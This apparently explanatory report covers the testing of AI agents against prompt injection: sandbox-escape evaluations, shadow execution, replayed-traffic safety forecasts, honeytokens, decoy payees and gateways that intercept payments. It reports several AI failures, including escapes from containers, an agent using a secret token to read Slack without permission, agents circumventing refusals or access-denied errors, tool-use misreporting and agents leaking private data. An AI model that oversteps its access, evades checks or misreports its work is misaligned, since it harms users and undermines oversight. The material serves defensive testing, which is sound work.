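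Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may run thousands of times, so a weakness the model finds in one run out of a hundred would probably come up many times.

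Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, placed the model in a container and put that container inside a second sandbox, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. They planted a known weakness in the inner sandbox for each of their 18 tasks. A model that escaped the container could prove it by reading a secret file in the virtual machine, but it was still cut off from the researchers' own computers.

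Large models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes, and Claude Mythos Preview later performed so well that the public tasks no longer challenged it. Marchand and colleagues had planted a weakness in every container, so these results don't show that models can escape from a well-configured one. During development, models also found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login details. The researchers now look for such shortcuts by reading the transcripts of successful escapes.

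For the accounts drill, a team can start with a simpler test by trying to reach an outside website, the live mail server and the bank from inside the sandbox, and confirming that every attempt fails. The harness needs checking as well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks a testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs model-written code. Asking the assistant to attempt an escape may be less informative, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse. If it does try and fails, that shows only that it found no way out in the time it had.

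The team also has to confirm that the task is possible, because agents that get stuck tend to act outside their permitted limits. Anthropic asks its evaluators to make this check. Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for each of their tasks and gave it to the model in a separate run. These runs confirmed that the tasks could be solved and that the harness recorded the successes.

A prompt injection drill involves two tasks, and testers need to check both. The agent must be able to process an ordinary invoice from start to finish, and the attacker's goal must also be achievable, because otherwise a broken payment tool would make the agent look resistant to fraud. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks the attacker's goal by giving it to the agent openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent refuses,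 a tester can run the necessary tool calls without the model, since AgentDojo stores the correct sequence for each goal.

### Is a closer copy always a better test?

Some of the evidence suggests that testers should make the copy as exact as is practical. Lark's real error messages differed from the ones in its documentation-based copy, and a test can't show the effect of a mistakenly granted permission if it leaves that permission out.

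Li, Fung and colleagues argue that simpler environments make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that carried a safety risk, while the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is for the best agent while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of realism. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks in both simple and realistic environments.

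A closer copy is also slower to run and reset, which limits the number of runs. If an attack hijacks the assistant one time in ten and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 35% chance of showing no failure, while thirty have a 4% chance. A team that has time for either ten runs in a full copy or several hundred with scripted tools will probably learn more about a rare failure from the scripted runs. It can then use the full copy to check whether the firm's own settings would stop the payment.

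Copied personal data is a harder case. Loading the real payroll file into the sandbox would give the assistant something worth stealing, but it would also create another place from which the salaries can leak. Network isolation doesn't keep the salaries out of the drill's logs.

A test payroll can use invented salaries, because real ones add almost nothing to the test. The assistant has to recognise the file as a confidential payroll from its name, layout and believable contents, but it cannot tell whether a particular person really earns £41,300. In their simulated applications, Wang and colleagues used real public posts where they could, masked users' names, and replaced sensitive details such as phone numbers with fakes. They also made the records refer to one another correctly. An invented payroll must likewise match the firm's other records, because an employee who appears only in the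 payroll would look odd.

Copied live credentials are more dangerous. A full copy of the accounts system may include the saved key that authorises payments at the bank. If it does, a single open connection would let the assistant move real money from inside the sandbox. Including the key makes the copy more exact, but leaves the network filter as the only protection for the firm's account.

A dummy key in the same format as the real one gives the team the same evidence about the assistant's decision, because the tool call contains the same account and the same £4,800 whether or not the bank would accept the key. If the team needs the bank's real replies, it can use a dedicated test account, as Wang and colleagues did for the services they copied.

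Replacing the key can make a drill less realistic, because the test account may have different limits from the real one. If the test account had a £1,000 limit, it would block the £4,800 payment, and the team wouldn't learn that the real account has no limit. The team can check the real account's limits in the bank's settings, without running an attack, and give the test account the same ones.

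## Shadow execution and replayed traffic

A copied system contains only the work that the security team thought to load into it. Shadow execution avoids this limitation by giving the agent real inputs and recording its outputs instead of acting on them. The accounts assistant can read this morning's mail and ask to pay a real supplier, but the system only logs the request.

### Forms of shadow execution

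The firm can run a second copy of the assistant beside the live one. Both receive each email as it arrives, but only the live assistant can change anything. The security team should enforce this by removing the copy's write permissions, because a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction not to make changes. In a drill, the team must also send the poisoned invoice only to the copy, so that the live assistant isn't attacked too.

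Even reading can have side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, so a clerk overlooks it, and fetching a link may reveal to the sender that somebody opened the message. A second copy of the agent also puts more load on live systems. *AgileLog* (2026) raises this problem for agents that read live data streams alongside applications that need fast answers.

A dry run describes each action without carrying it out. Some software has a preview mode that checks a request and reports what would have happened, for example that a payment would have failed because the payee is new. This tests the software's real rules without moving money. Asking the agent what it would do gives much weaker evidence, because agents don't always do what they write, as Ying and colleagues found.

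To fork the assistant, the team takes a snapshot of its files, memory and running programs, then starts one or more copies from that snapshot. Each copy can write to its own branch, so the team can present the same invoice thirty times from the same saved state, which helps with occasional failures.

The snapshot has to cover more than the documents the agent is working on. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), which proposes operating-system support for such branches, notes that agents also run commands that install packages and change hidden settings files. Live data is harder to fork. According to *AgileLog*, testers who work with data streams usually create a separate stream for their test events, so they lose the realistic production data that would expose unusual cases. The paper proposes an event log that can be forked.

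Testers can also work from a recorded conversation. They cut it off before a chosen step and have a model produce that step again. This doesn't require a live system, and they can do it with a very large number of recordings.

### What happens after a withheld write

Withholding writes keeps a shadow run safe but makes it less realistic as it goes on. Suppose the shadow copy, but not the working assistant, receives an invoice from a new supplier. The harness records each write the copy attempts and returns a confirmation.

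| Step | Shadow copy's action | Result in service | Result in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the invoice | The invoice | The same invoice |
| 2 | Adds the supplier as a payee | Confirmation | Confirmation, but no new payee |
| 3 | Looks up the payee before paying | The supplier's entry | No entry |
| 4 | Emails a clerk to ask what went wrong | Step not needed | Confirmation, but no email |
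| 5 | Checks for the clerk's answer | Step not needed | No answer |

The run stops matching live service at step 3, when the copy reads a payee list that is missing the supplier it added. From then on, the copy is responding to a fault in the test. If it adds the supplier again or tries another way to pay, the team can't tell whether the deployed assistant would do the same.

If the working assistant handles the same invoice, the copy may find that the supplier has already been added to the list and the invoice paid, although the copy did neither.

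Many drills end before the shadow copy diverges much from the working assistant. In the payroll attack, the assistant only reads data before it issues the call to email the file, so the shadow copy reaches that call under nearly the same conditions. Divergence matters more in an attack with several stages, such as one that has the assistant add a payee today and pay it next week.

*Cordon* (2026) describes software that delays divergence by applying the agent's changes to a temporary view of the files and settings, which the agent then reads from. If the payee list were a local file, the copy would find the new supplier at step 3, and the software would discard the change after the run. This works only for local state that the software can control. When a tool changes something elsewhere, Cordon either blocks the call or records that the agent crossed the boundary, but it can't generate the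 response that would have followed, such as a clerk's reply to an undelivered email.

The other option is to invent the missing replies. Nubank, a digital bank, did this when it screened new versions of its customer service agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test agent that used the live tools' definitions, while tools that keep state returned synthetic replies in the correct format. Nubank could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But most of the engineering effort went into connecting the parts, and staff had to keep the definitions, examples and logins in line with the live service.

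*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes stand-in tools that match each call to a recorded one by its arguments and the session state, then return the recorded reply. Those replies are no longer valid once the agent takes a path that nobody recorded. A successful attack will almost certainly lead the agent onto such a path. For example, a hijacked assistant might request the payroll file during an invoice task, and an ordinary recording of that task contains no such request.

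### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed public test of replay comes from OpenAI, which uses it to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which gives them a "prefix", and delete the rest.
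2. The new model writes the next response to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a measuring procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, in practice a prompt for a grading model. The share of responses that the grader flags is their forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same procedure on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

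In the paper's notation, r(X→Y) is the rate of a given misbehaviour when model X responds to prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate once X is deployed. The method uses r(X→Y) to estimate r(X).

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the results of tools. They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, and applied the method to earlier releases retrospectively.

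### How accurate the forecasts were

One comparison was with OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no prediction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16, so the simulation still looks better, but by much less than in the headline figures.

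The simulation also predicted actual rates. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The correlation makes the simulation look a little better than it is, because some of these behaviours are nearly a hundred times as common as others, and the previous model's rates would probably have predicted most of that difference.

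The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that simply reused the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

The simulation didn't beat that simple assumption overall. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this difference to choose between the two methods, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

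The timing also weakens the GPT-5.4 result somewhat. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. They hadn't looked at the outcomes when they made the April forecasts, but the model was already in use. The March forecasts beat the difficult prompts by a margin that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The final margin was borderline (p = 0.047), after the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse.

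A firm updating its accounts assistant could therefore use replay to look for changes in behaviour, but it shouldn't rely on the exact rates. Replay may also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, reached users. However, this is only one behaviour, and it was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

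### Errors from the set-up and errors from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues collected conversations GPT-5.4 had after its release and had it respond to them again in the simulation.

If the set-up were perfect, the model would misbehave as often in the simulation as it had in service. The researchers call any gap environment fidelity error. They then compared GPT-5.4's responses to its own prefixes with its responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2, the previous model, in the same set-up. They call that gap prefix fidelity error. Expressed as ratios, the two errors multiply to give the total:

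r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first bracketed term is the environment error and the second is the prefix error. If the set-up doubles a rate and the old conversations halve it, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

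A firm can use this check before it runs any attack by replaying the current assistant on its own recorded tasks and comparing the results with what the assistant did at the time. If the replayed assistant pays invoices twice and the real one never did, the test set-up has a fault that the team needs to fix.

Old conversations caused smaller errors, but they go out of date. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more within a single release than between releases, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions at the time. Newer recordings may therefore give better forecasts. An accounts department would also want recordings from the end of the financial year, when its mail looks different.

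### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Most of the ChatGPT work involved regenerating a single response, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it next hears from its user. Many of those calls depend on files and services that have changed since the recording. According to Williams and colleagues, testers often can't rebuild the exact state of everything the agent used, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems is too dangerous.

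They had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does, but gave it much more information. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and for which the full state of the code was available. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, while another copy of GPT-5.4 imitated the tools using four resources.

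The simulator had access to the original run, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same call as the old one, and a plausible variation when the call was similar. It also reproduced temporary failures such as lost connections, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original run is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one.

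The simulator also had a container with the code as it stood at the time, including files the employee hadn't yet added to version control. When a command needed no network or other outside state, the simulator could run it there and return the real output. For other calls, it could search a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations to see what a given tool's replies normally look like. Finally, it had read-only access to network services, so it could check what a request would probably have returned.

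To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a task and two endings in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. Giving the simulator all four resources raised the share of simulated endings that the judge mistook for real from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. Each resource seemed to help on its own, and the gains added up. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn.

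OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own past tasks and reported that its rates of misbehavior matched those in the real records "just about, within error bars." GPT-5.5 was worse in most categories.

These results are impressive for such a difficult setting, but the judge and the simulator used the same underlying model and may share blind spots. The method also depends on unusually good records. Software teams save every version of their code, but an accounts department may keep all its email and still be unable to reconstruct what the ledger showed at a given time. Read-only access also carries some risk, because a search request sent to an outside service can contain private data.

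OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time, as a judge based on Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of cases.

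In one of the flagged runs, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Nobody had attacked the agent or planted anything for it to find. Replay is well suited to finding failures like this, where an agent oversteps during ordinary work.

### Putting an attack into a recorded task

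A representative replay estimates how often ordinary work goes wrong. It can't replace an adversarial drill, because a firm's recorded mail may contain no attacks. The accounts assistant could handle every invoice from last quarter correctly and still obey the first one that contains hidden instructions.

Rare failures cause a similar problem. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial testing for rarer failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the bias. That would help only if the old conversations include situations that can trigger the failure.

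A security team can get some of the benefits of both by inserting an attack into a recording. It picks a task in which the assistant processed a real invoice without trouble, and cuts the recording just before the mail tool returns that invoice. It then adds the hidden instructions to the invoice and lets the assistant continue from there with simulated tools. The clerk's request, the earlier emails and the clutter in the mailbox are all genuine. Williams and colleagues found that replayed work is also harder for models to recognise as a test than invented work.

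The altered invoice has to fit the rest of the recording. If an earlier email mentions a bill for £3,900, an invoice for £4,800 will look suspicious for reasons unrelated to the attack. The team should also run the original invoice from the same point, with the same model settings and tools. If the assistant opens the payroll file both times, the hidden text isn't the cause. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly recommends keeping everything the same except the change under test when comparing two versions of an agent.

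When the team tests a new version of the assistant, the recorded steps come from the old version. The new version might never have opened the invoice in that way, or might have asked the clerk a question first. A drill that starts mid-task therefore shows what the agent does from that point, but gives little evidence of how often it would reach that point.

Starting a test partway through a run is still an efficient way to study an important moment. One of OpenAI's tests begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused an agent's command. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did. In another test, the agent met a warning or restriction in its working environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

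A firm could start its own drill just after the payment system has held the assistant's £4,800 request. The team could then see how the assistant behaves when stuck, as several agents were in the summer's incidents, without waiting for it to get stuck by itself.

Past failures are another source of attacks. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in deployment. For an accounts department, a fraudulent invoice that a clerk caught last month may be a better starting point than one the security team invents. The share of inserted attacks that succeed does not by itself predict losses, which also depend on how often real attackers try.

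### Privacy of replayed traffic

Recorded tasks contain whatever people wrote or attached, usually expecting the agent to use it once. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account details and identifying information before any testing, and published only aggregate results.

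Such exclusions make a replay less representative. The forecasts cover only the remaining traffic, which also lacked conversations with file attachments because the software couldn't process them. A replay of the accounts assistant's traffic with the same gap would be almost useless, since most invoices arrive as attachments.

The firm's suppliers have probably never had a chance to opt out of testing. The team can protect them by removing personal details, but simply deleting those details may ruin the test. If every account number becomes a row of asterisks, the assistant can't notice that a supplier's latest invoice gives a different account from the previous one. A better method is to replace each number with a fake one in a valid format and use the same fake wherever the original appeared.

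Automatic redaction will miss some private details, such as an illness mentioned in an apology for late payment. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* describes a method in which someone who knows the field reviews each redacted recording before testers use it. The review takes time, so a firm may be better off using a few hundred well-chosen tasks than its entire archive.

A shadow copy on live mail leaves less opportunity for this, because it receives messages as they arrive. The firm has to rely on limiting who can read the copy's logs and deleting them soon after the test. It should also check where the copy runs. If the firm is trying out another company's model, it sends that company its suppliers' mail and bank details before deciding whether to buy the product.

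Outside testers have no access to private recordings, but they can sometimes use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats whose users had explicitly agreed to their release. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data, even though the WildChat conversations dated from 2023 and 2024. But WildChat contains ordinary chats, and the researchers caution that public substitutes for recordings of agents' work would need separate testing. An outsider who wants to test the accounts assistant this way would still need recordings from the firm.

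## Canary data and decoy accounts

The accounts assistant can expose any real data it can reach during a drill, whether the drill uses a copied system, a recording or the live mailbox. The security team can avoid much of that risk by using fake data and decoy accounts as the targets instead.

Canary data is planted records, credentials or accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of them suggests misuse. For the accounts drill, the team could plant an invented payroll file and have the hidden text in the invoice ask for it. If the assistant emails the file to a stranger, the team sees the failure without exposing any employee's real salary.

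Engineers also use the word "canary" for two things unrelated to catching intruders. A canary release gives new software to a few users first, so that faults show up before everyone has it. A canary string is a random marker that benchmark designers put in their files so that AI developers can find those files and keep them out of training data.

### Honeytokens

Security staff usually call a planted record a honeytoken. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word on a mailing list in February 2003, extending the idea of the honeypot, a computer set up for intruders to attack. In a reply the same day, Lance Spitzner (2003) suggested writing a document titled "payroll", filling it with anything, and including a unique tracking number that monitoring software could look for on the network.

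Planting false data to catch misuse is much older than the term for it. An article published by Symantec (2003) mentions map makers who added invented roads to catch competitors copying their maps. Its main example is a hospital that adds a patient called John F. Kennedy to its records. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping.

The short history in *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake passwords stored among real ones as a later version. It also lists Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst for generating links and documents that raise an alert when someone opens them. Defenders can now plant decoys for agents too. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests adding fake entries for MCP servers, the services through which many agents get their tools.

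### Making a decoy and reading its alerts

A decoy needs a value that appears nowhere else. Spitzner's tracking number had 20 random characters, and *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, uses 64-character strings. A string like that would look odd in a payroll, but an invented employee's staff number or email address can be just as distinctive. A salary of £41,300 wouldn't work because it might also appear in an ordinary email, and a mail filter that blocked every message containing that figure would stop real mail.

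The team also needs to know when something accesses the decoy. Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?* explains that a Canarytoken link reports the public network address of the machine that opened it. The Word and Excel versions raise an alert when someone opens them in those programs. These alerts are better at detecting human intruders than agents. An agent may extract the text of a spreadsheet without starting Excel, and a sandbox that blocks outgoing connections will also block the alert. Even when the alert arrives, the network address may identify only the firm's server, which could be running several agents.

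The harness log therefore has to record which agent used the decoy, at which step and through which tool. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) proposes a similar record for multi-agent systems. Each entry lists the exposed value, the time, the recipient if known, and the channel, such as a tool call, shared memory or a message to another agent.

Using a different decoy in each place makes an alert easier to trace. Symantec's article suggests planting a different fake login in each executive's mailbox, so that the login an intruder tries reveals whose mail they have read. The accounts team could likewise change the invented staff number for every run. If the team kept a list, it could match a number that turned up in a report a week later to the run it came from. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* recommends recording each token's name, location and purpose.

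Decoys give better protection when no real secrets sit beside them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate the chance of detecting a leak when an attacker takes one credential at random from those the model can see:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy that has leaked. With one real key, four decoys and a β of 10%, the chance of detection is 72%, and the attacker has a 20% chance of getting the real key. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the real credentials stay in the software that runs the tools, and the model receives only decoys. Then m is zero, the chance of detection rises to 90%, and the model has no real key to reveal. But the formula assumes that the attacker can't tell real credentials from decoys, and a label such as "live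 database key" would break that assumption.

The value of β may be much higher than 10% if the detector searches only for exact copies, since a leaked value can be encoded or reworded. In tests on a small open model, Chauhan and Revankar found that exact matching scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that read the model's internal activity scored 0.998 in controlled conditions, but a firm that rents its model from a vendor usually has no access to that activity. The study left out credentials passed in tool calls, where the accounts team most needs to look. But a drill usually involves few enough runs that someone can read every message the assistant tried to send.

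### What a signal proves

A signal is strong evidence only if the team knows what caused it. Possible events involving the planted payroll file range from meaningless to conclusive.

| Event | Possible innocent cause | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A search index or backup program opens the file | Routine maintenance | Nothing about the assistant |
| The assistant opens the file | It was looking for another document | It has access to the folder |
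| The assistant copies a row into a draft | A careless summary | It handles private data badly, but nothing has leaked |
| The assistant issues a call to email the file to the outside address | A user asked it to | It has failed, if no user asked |
| The file arrives at the outside address | The same | The firm's other controls failed too |

Routine software often sets off decoys. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, administrators who wanted alerts only for login attempts complained that vulnerability scanners and ordinary directory queries were also triggering alerts on their decoy accounts. Thinkst notes that a decoy email with an embedded image can raise an alert just because a mail program displays the image. The accounts team can plant its decoys a few days before sending the invoice and see what triggers them in the meantime.

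According to Symantec's article, even a person who opens a honeytoken may be confused rather than malicious, and investigators will need other evidence. For the assistant, the best additional evidence is a second run with the same planted file and a clean invoice, which is the same comparison that a replayed task needs.

The absence of an alert is weaker evidence than an alert, especially if the team monitors only what leaves the system. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems. It found privacy violations in 68.8% of messages between agents and 27.2% of final outputs, and calculated that auditing outputs alone would miss 41.7% of violations. For example, an alert on outgoing mail won't trigger if the accounts assistant passes the payroll to a scheduling agent that shouldn't see it.

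### Decoy recipients and payees

The team can also plant the destination. If the address in the hidden text belongs to a mailbox the team controls, the assistant's email can really be delivered without reaching a stranger. If the unknown bank account belongs to the firm, the £4,800 can be paid and then returned.

Sending a real payment to a decoy account makes the drill more realistic than blocking or faking the payment. The firm's actual limits and approval rules apply, the bank returns its own messages, and the ledger matches the bank balance, so the assistant can keep working without encountering an inconsistency. The team also learns whether anything else in the firm would have stopped the payment.

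A decoy recipient doesn't make real data safe. If the assistant sends the real payroll to the team's mailbox, the testers can read everyone's salary, so the file must be a decoy too. The bank may also treat the payment as fraud and freeze an account the firm needs, so the amount should be small enough that a delay would do no damage.

The larger weakness is that a decoy protects only the route the team expected. A hijacked assistant might copy the message to a supplier, or pay a different account after the first payment fails. To cover those cases, the team needs to intercept the assistant's actions, which the team can then also redirect to a decoy.

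### Invented people in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* shows the uses and limits of decoys. The study's six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They could install software and rewrite their own instructions. The agents went live on 2 February 2026, and the study ended on 17 February.

Shapira and colleagues kept the agents' virtual machines separate from the researchers' own computers and files. The chat servers were private, and the agents had their own email accounts instead of access to anyone's personal mail. For one test, the researchers invented an owner, Danny, a graphic designer in Austin. They filled Danny's mailbox with correspondence containing a Social Security number, bank details and private medical information, and one researcher played a shop that owed Danny a refund.

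A researcher posing as a colleague then asked Danny's agent, Jarvis, for the emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the complete emails, it sent them with the number and bank details included. This was a serious failure, but it exposed no real person's data because Danny was fictional.

A similar test on Ash had no such protection. Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the text of nine of them. These emails were the agent's actual correspondence, much of it with members of the lab. The first test produced the same kind of evidence without exposing real people's messages.

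Other failures had little to do with secrets. Ash recognised an impostor in a shared channel, but accepted the same impostor as its owner in a new private chat and let them delete its memory and change who controlled it. The paper reports that two agents told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days, but the project's website, which Shapira and colleagues built later using the agents' logs, says about an hour. The shorter figure seems more likely, because the paper also reports only about 60,000 tokens, very little text for nine days of conversation.

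The website lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved safely. Ash refused more than 14 variants of a prompt injection. Jarvis had already given away Danny's bank details, but refused to change the account number in the stored emails.

The protections kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers but did much less to protect anyone else. The agents had open internet access and working email, and some could post on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. Ash published a document there that named six researchers without their consent.

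### Decoys that look false

A decoy that looks false can ruin a drill without anyone noticing. In 2003 the hacker Adrian Lamo dismissed honeytokens, saying he ran credit checks to confirm that stolen Social Security numbers were real. Spitzner replied that this shouldn't matter because the alarm would already have gone off, according to a press report carried by Information Security News.

Spitzner's answer works for an intruder who has no legitimate reason to open the record. It works less well for the accounts assistant, which may have good reasons to open the payroll, so the alarm that matters is the one triggered when it tries to send the file. If the assistant recognizes the decoy after opening it and therefore doesn't send it, the team may record a pass for an assistant that would have sent the real payroll.

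*PHANTOM* criticises existing honeytokens for being static and tries to generate ones that fit the organisation. Chauhan and Revankar point out that fake keys made from a template can differ from real ones in length, opening characters or check digits. The hospital's fake patient record for John F. Kennedy was meant to attract attention, which helps catch a nosy employee, but a famous name in a payroll would probably look like a test to an AI agent.

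### Decoys that escape the drill

A convincing decoy can fool people and systems outside the drill too. If the team adds an invented employee to the live payroll instead of a separate file, the finance director may report the wrong wage bill, or the payroll software may try to pay someone who doesn't exist.

Agents can spread a decoy through their summaries and memories. In one study, an agent named Ash wiped its mail set-up to try to protect a secret, which was an invented password. The next day, Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of recent events, and it described the episode on Moltbook. An agent from outside the study then put Ash on a public "arrests" list for credential theft, treating the worthless password as real.

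Because the invented staff number is unique, the accounts team can search for it after the drill in the assistant's memory, the mailboxes, the shared drive and any connected agents, and remove whatever it finds. The team also has to search for the decoy supplier and bank account. These searches will miss reworded copies, so someone should also read the memory entries the assistant wrote during the drill.

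### Controlling every name

An invented name may already belong to someone. In one of the tests Anthropic described in July, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Checking that a name is unused isn't enough, because anyone can still take it, including the model under test. In another of the tests, a fictional company's instructions told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name.

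Testers must control the decoy itself and every name, domain and package it refers to, including any links, contact details and software mentioned inside a decoy document. A fake invoice might contain a supplier's website, a phone number, a bank account and an email address in the signature, and the assistant could use any of them.

The simplest solution for domains is to buy one. Internet standards reserve endings such as .example and .test, so nobody can register them, but email to those addresses will fail and an agent may recognise them as placeholders. For package names, the team can publish a harmless package under the name it plans to use, or run a private registry and make sure the assistant can't reach the public one. A decoy login should lead to a system the firm runs, as in Symantec's example, where the fake finance server is a honeypot.

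A made-up number in a valid format can match a living person's, which is easy to overlook. Danny's invented details included a Social Security number and an account number at a real bank. A payment drill should use an account the firm has opened, even if the team expects to stop the payment.

A real person may share a decoy's name, so the team should attach only contact details that it owns, and nothing that would hurt that person. When a researcher had the agent Ash spread a false accusation, the accused was "Haman Harasha", Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so probably no real person was defamed.

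The firm has to keep control of the decoy supplier's domain after the drill ends. An old invoice from the drill may stay in the mail archive for years, and the assistant may find it while looking for something else. If the domain has lapsed, a stranger can buy it and receive whatever the assistant sends there.

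## Intercepting actions before they take effect

A decoy account protects the firm only if the hijacked assistant pays that account. To stop a payment to any other account, the security team has to act after the assistant decides to pay but before the money moves. An action is interceptable if there is time between the decision and its effect for something outside the agent to intervene, since a hijacked agent can't be relied on to stop itself. That time may be milliseconds, while software checks a tool call, or days, while a payment waits in a queue.

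### One payment through a gateway

If the assistant follows the hidden text and requests a payment of £4,800 to the unknown account, the call goes to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against the firm's rules. The assistant has no bank key of its own. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which a separate connector holds the credentials and can use them only with a current authorisation from the gateway.

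The gateway checks the call against records that the assistant can't change. It looks for the account in the list of approved payees, and ignores a claim in the invoice that the finance director has already agreed. If a record is missing or a check fails to run, the gateway should refuse the call, so that a fault never counts as approval. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues built such a gateway in *LEANGUARD* (2026).

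The gateway can then release the payment, block it, or hold it until somebody decides. It can also redirect the payment to the firm's decoy account by replacing the account number. In each case, it sends the assistant a reply.

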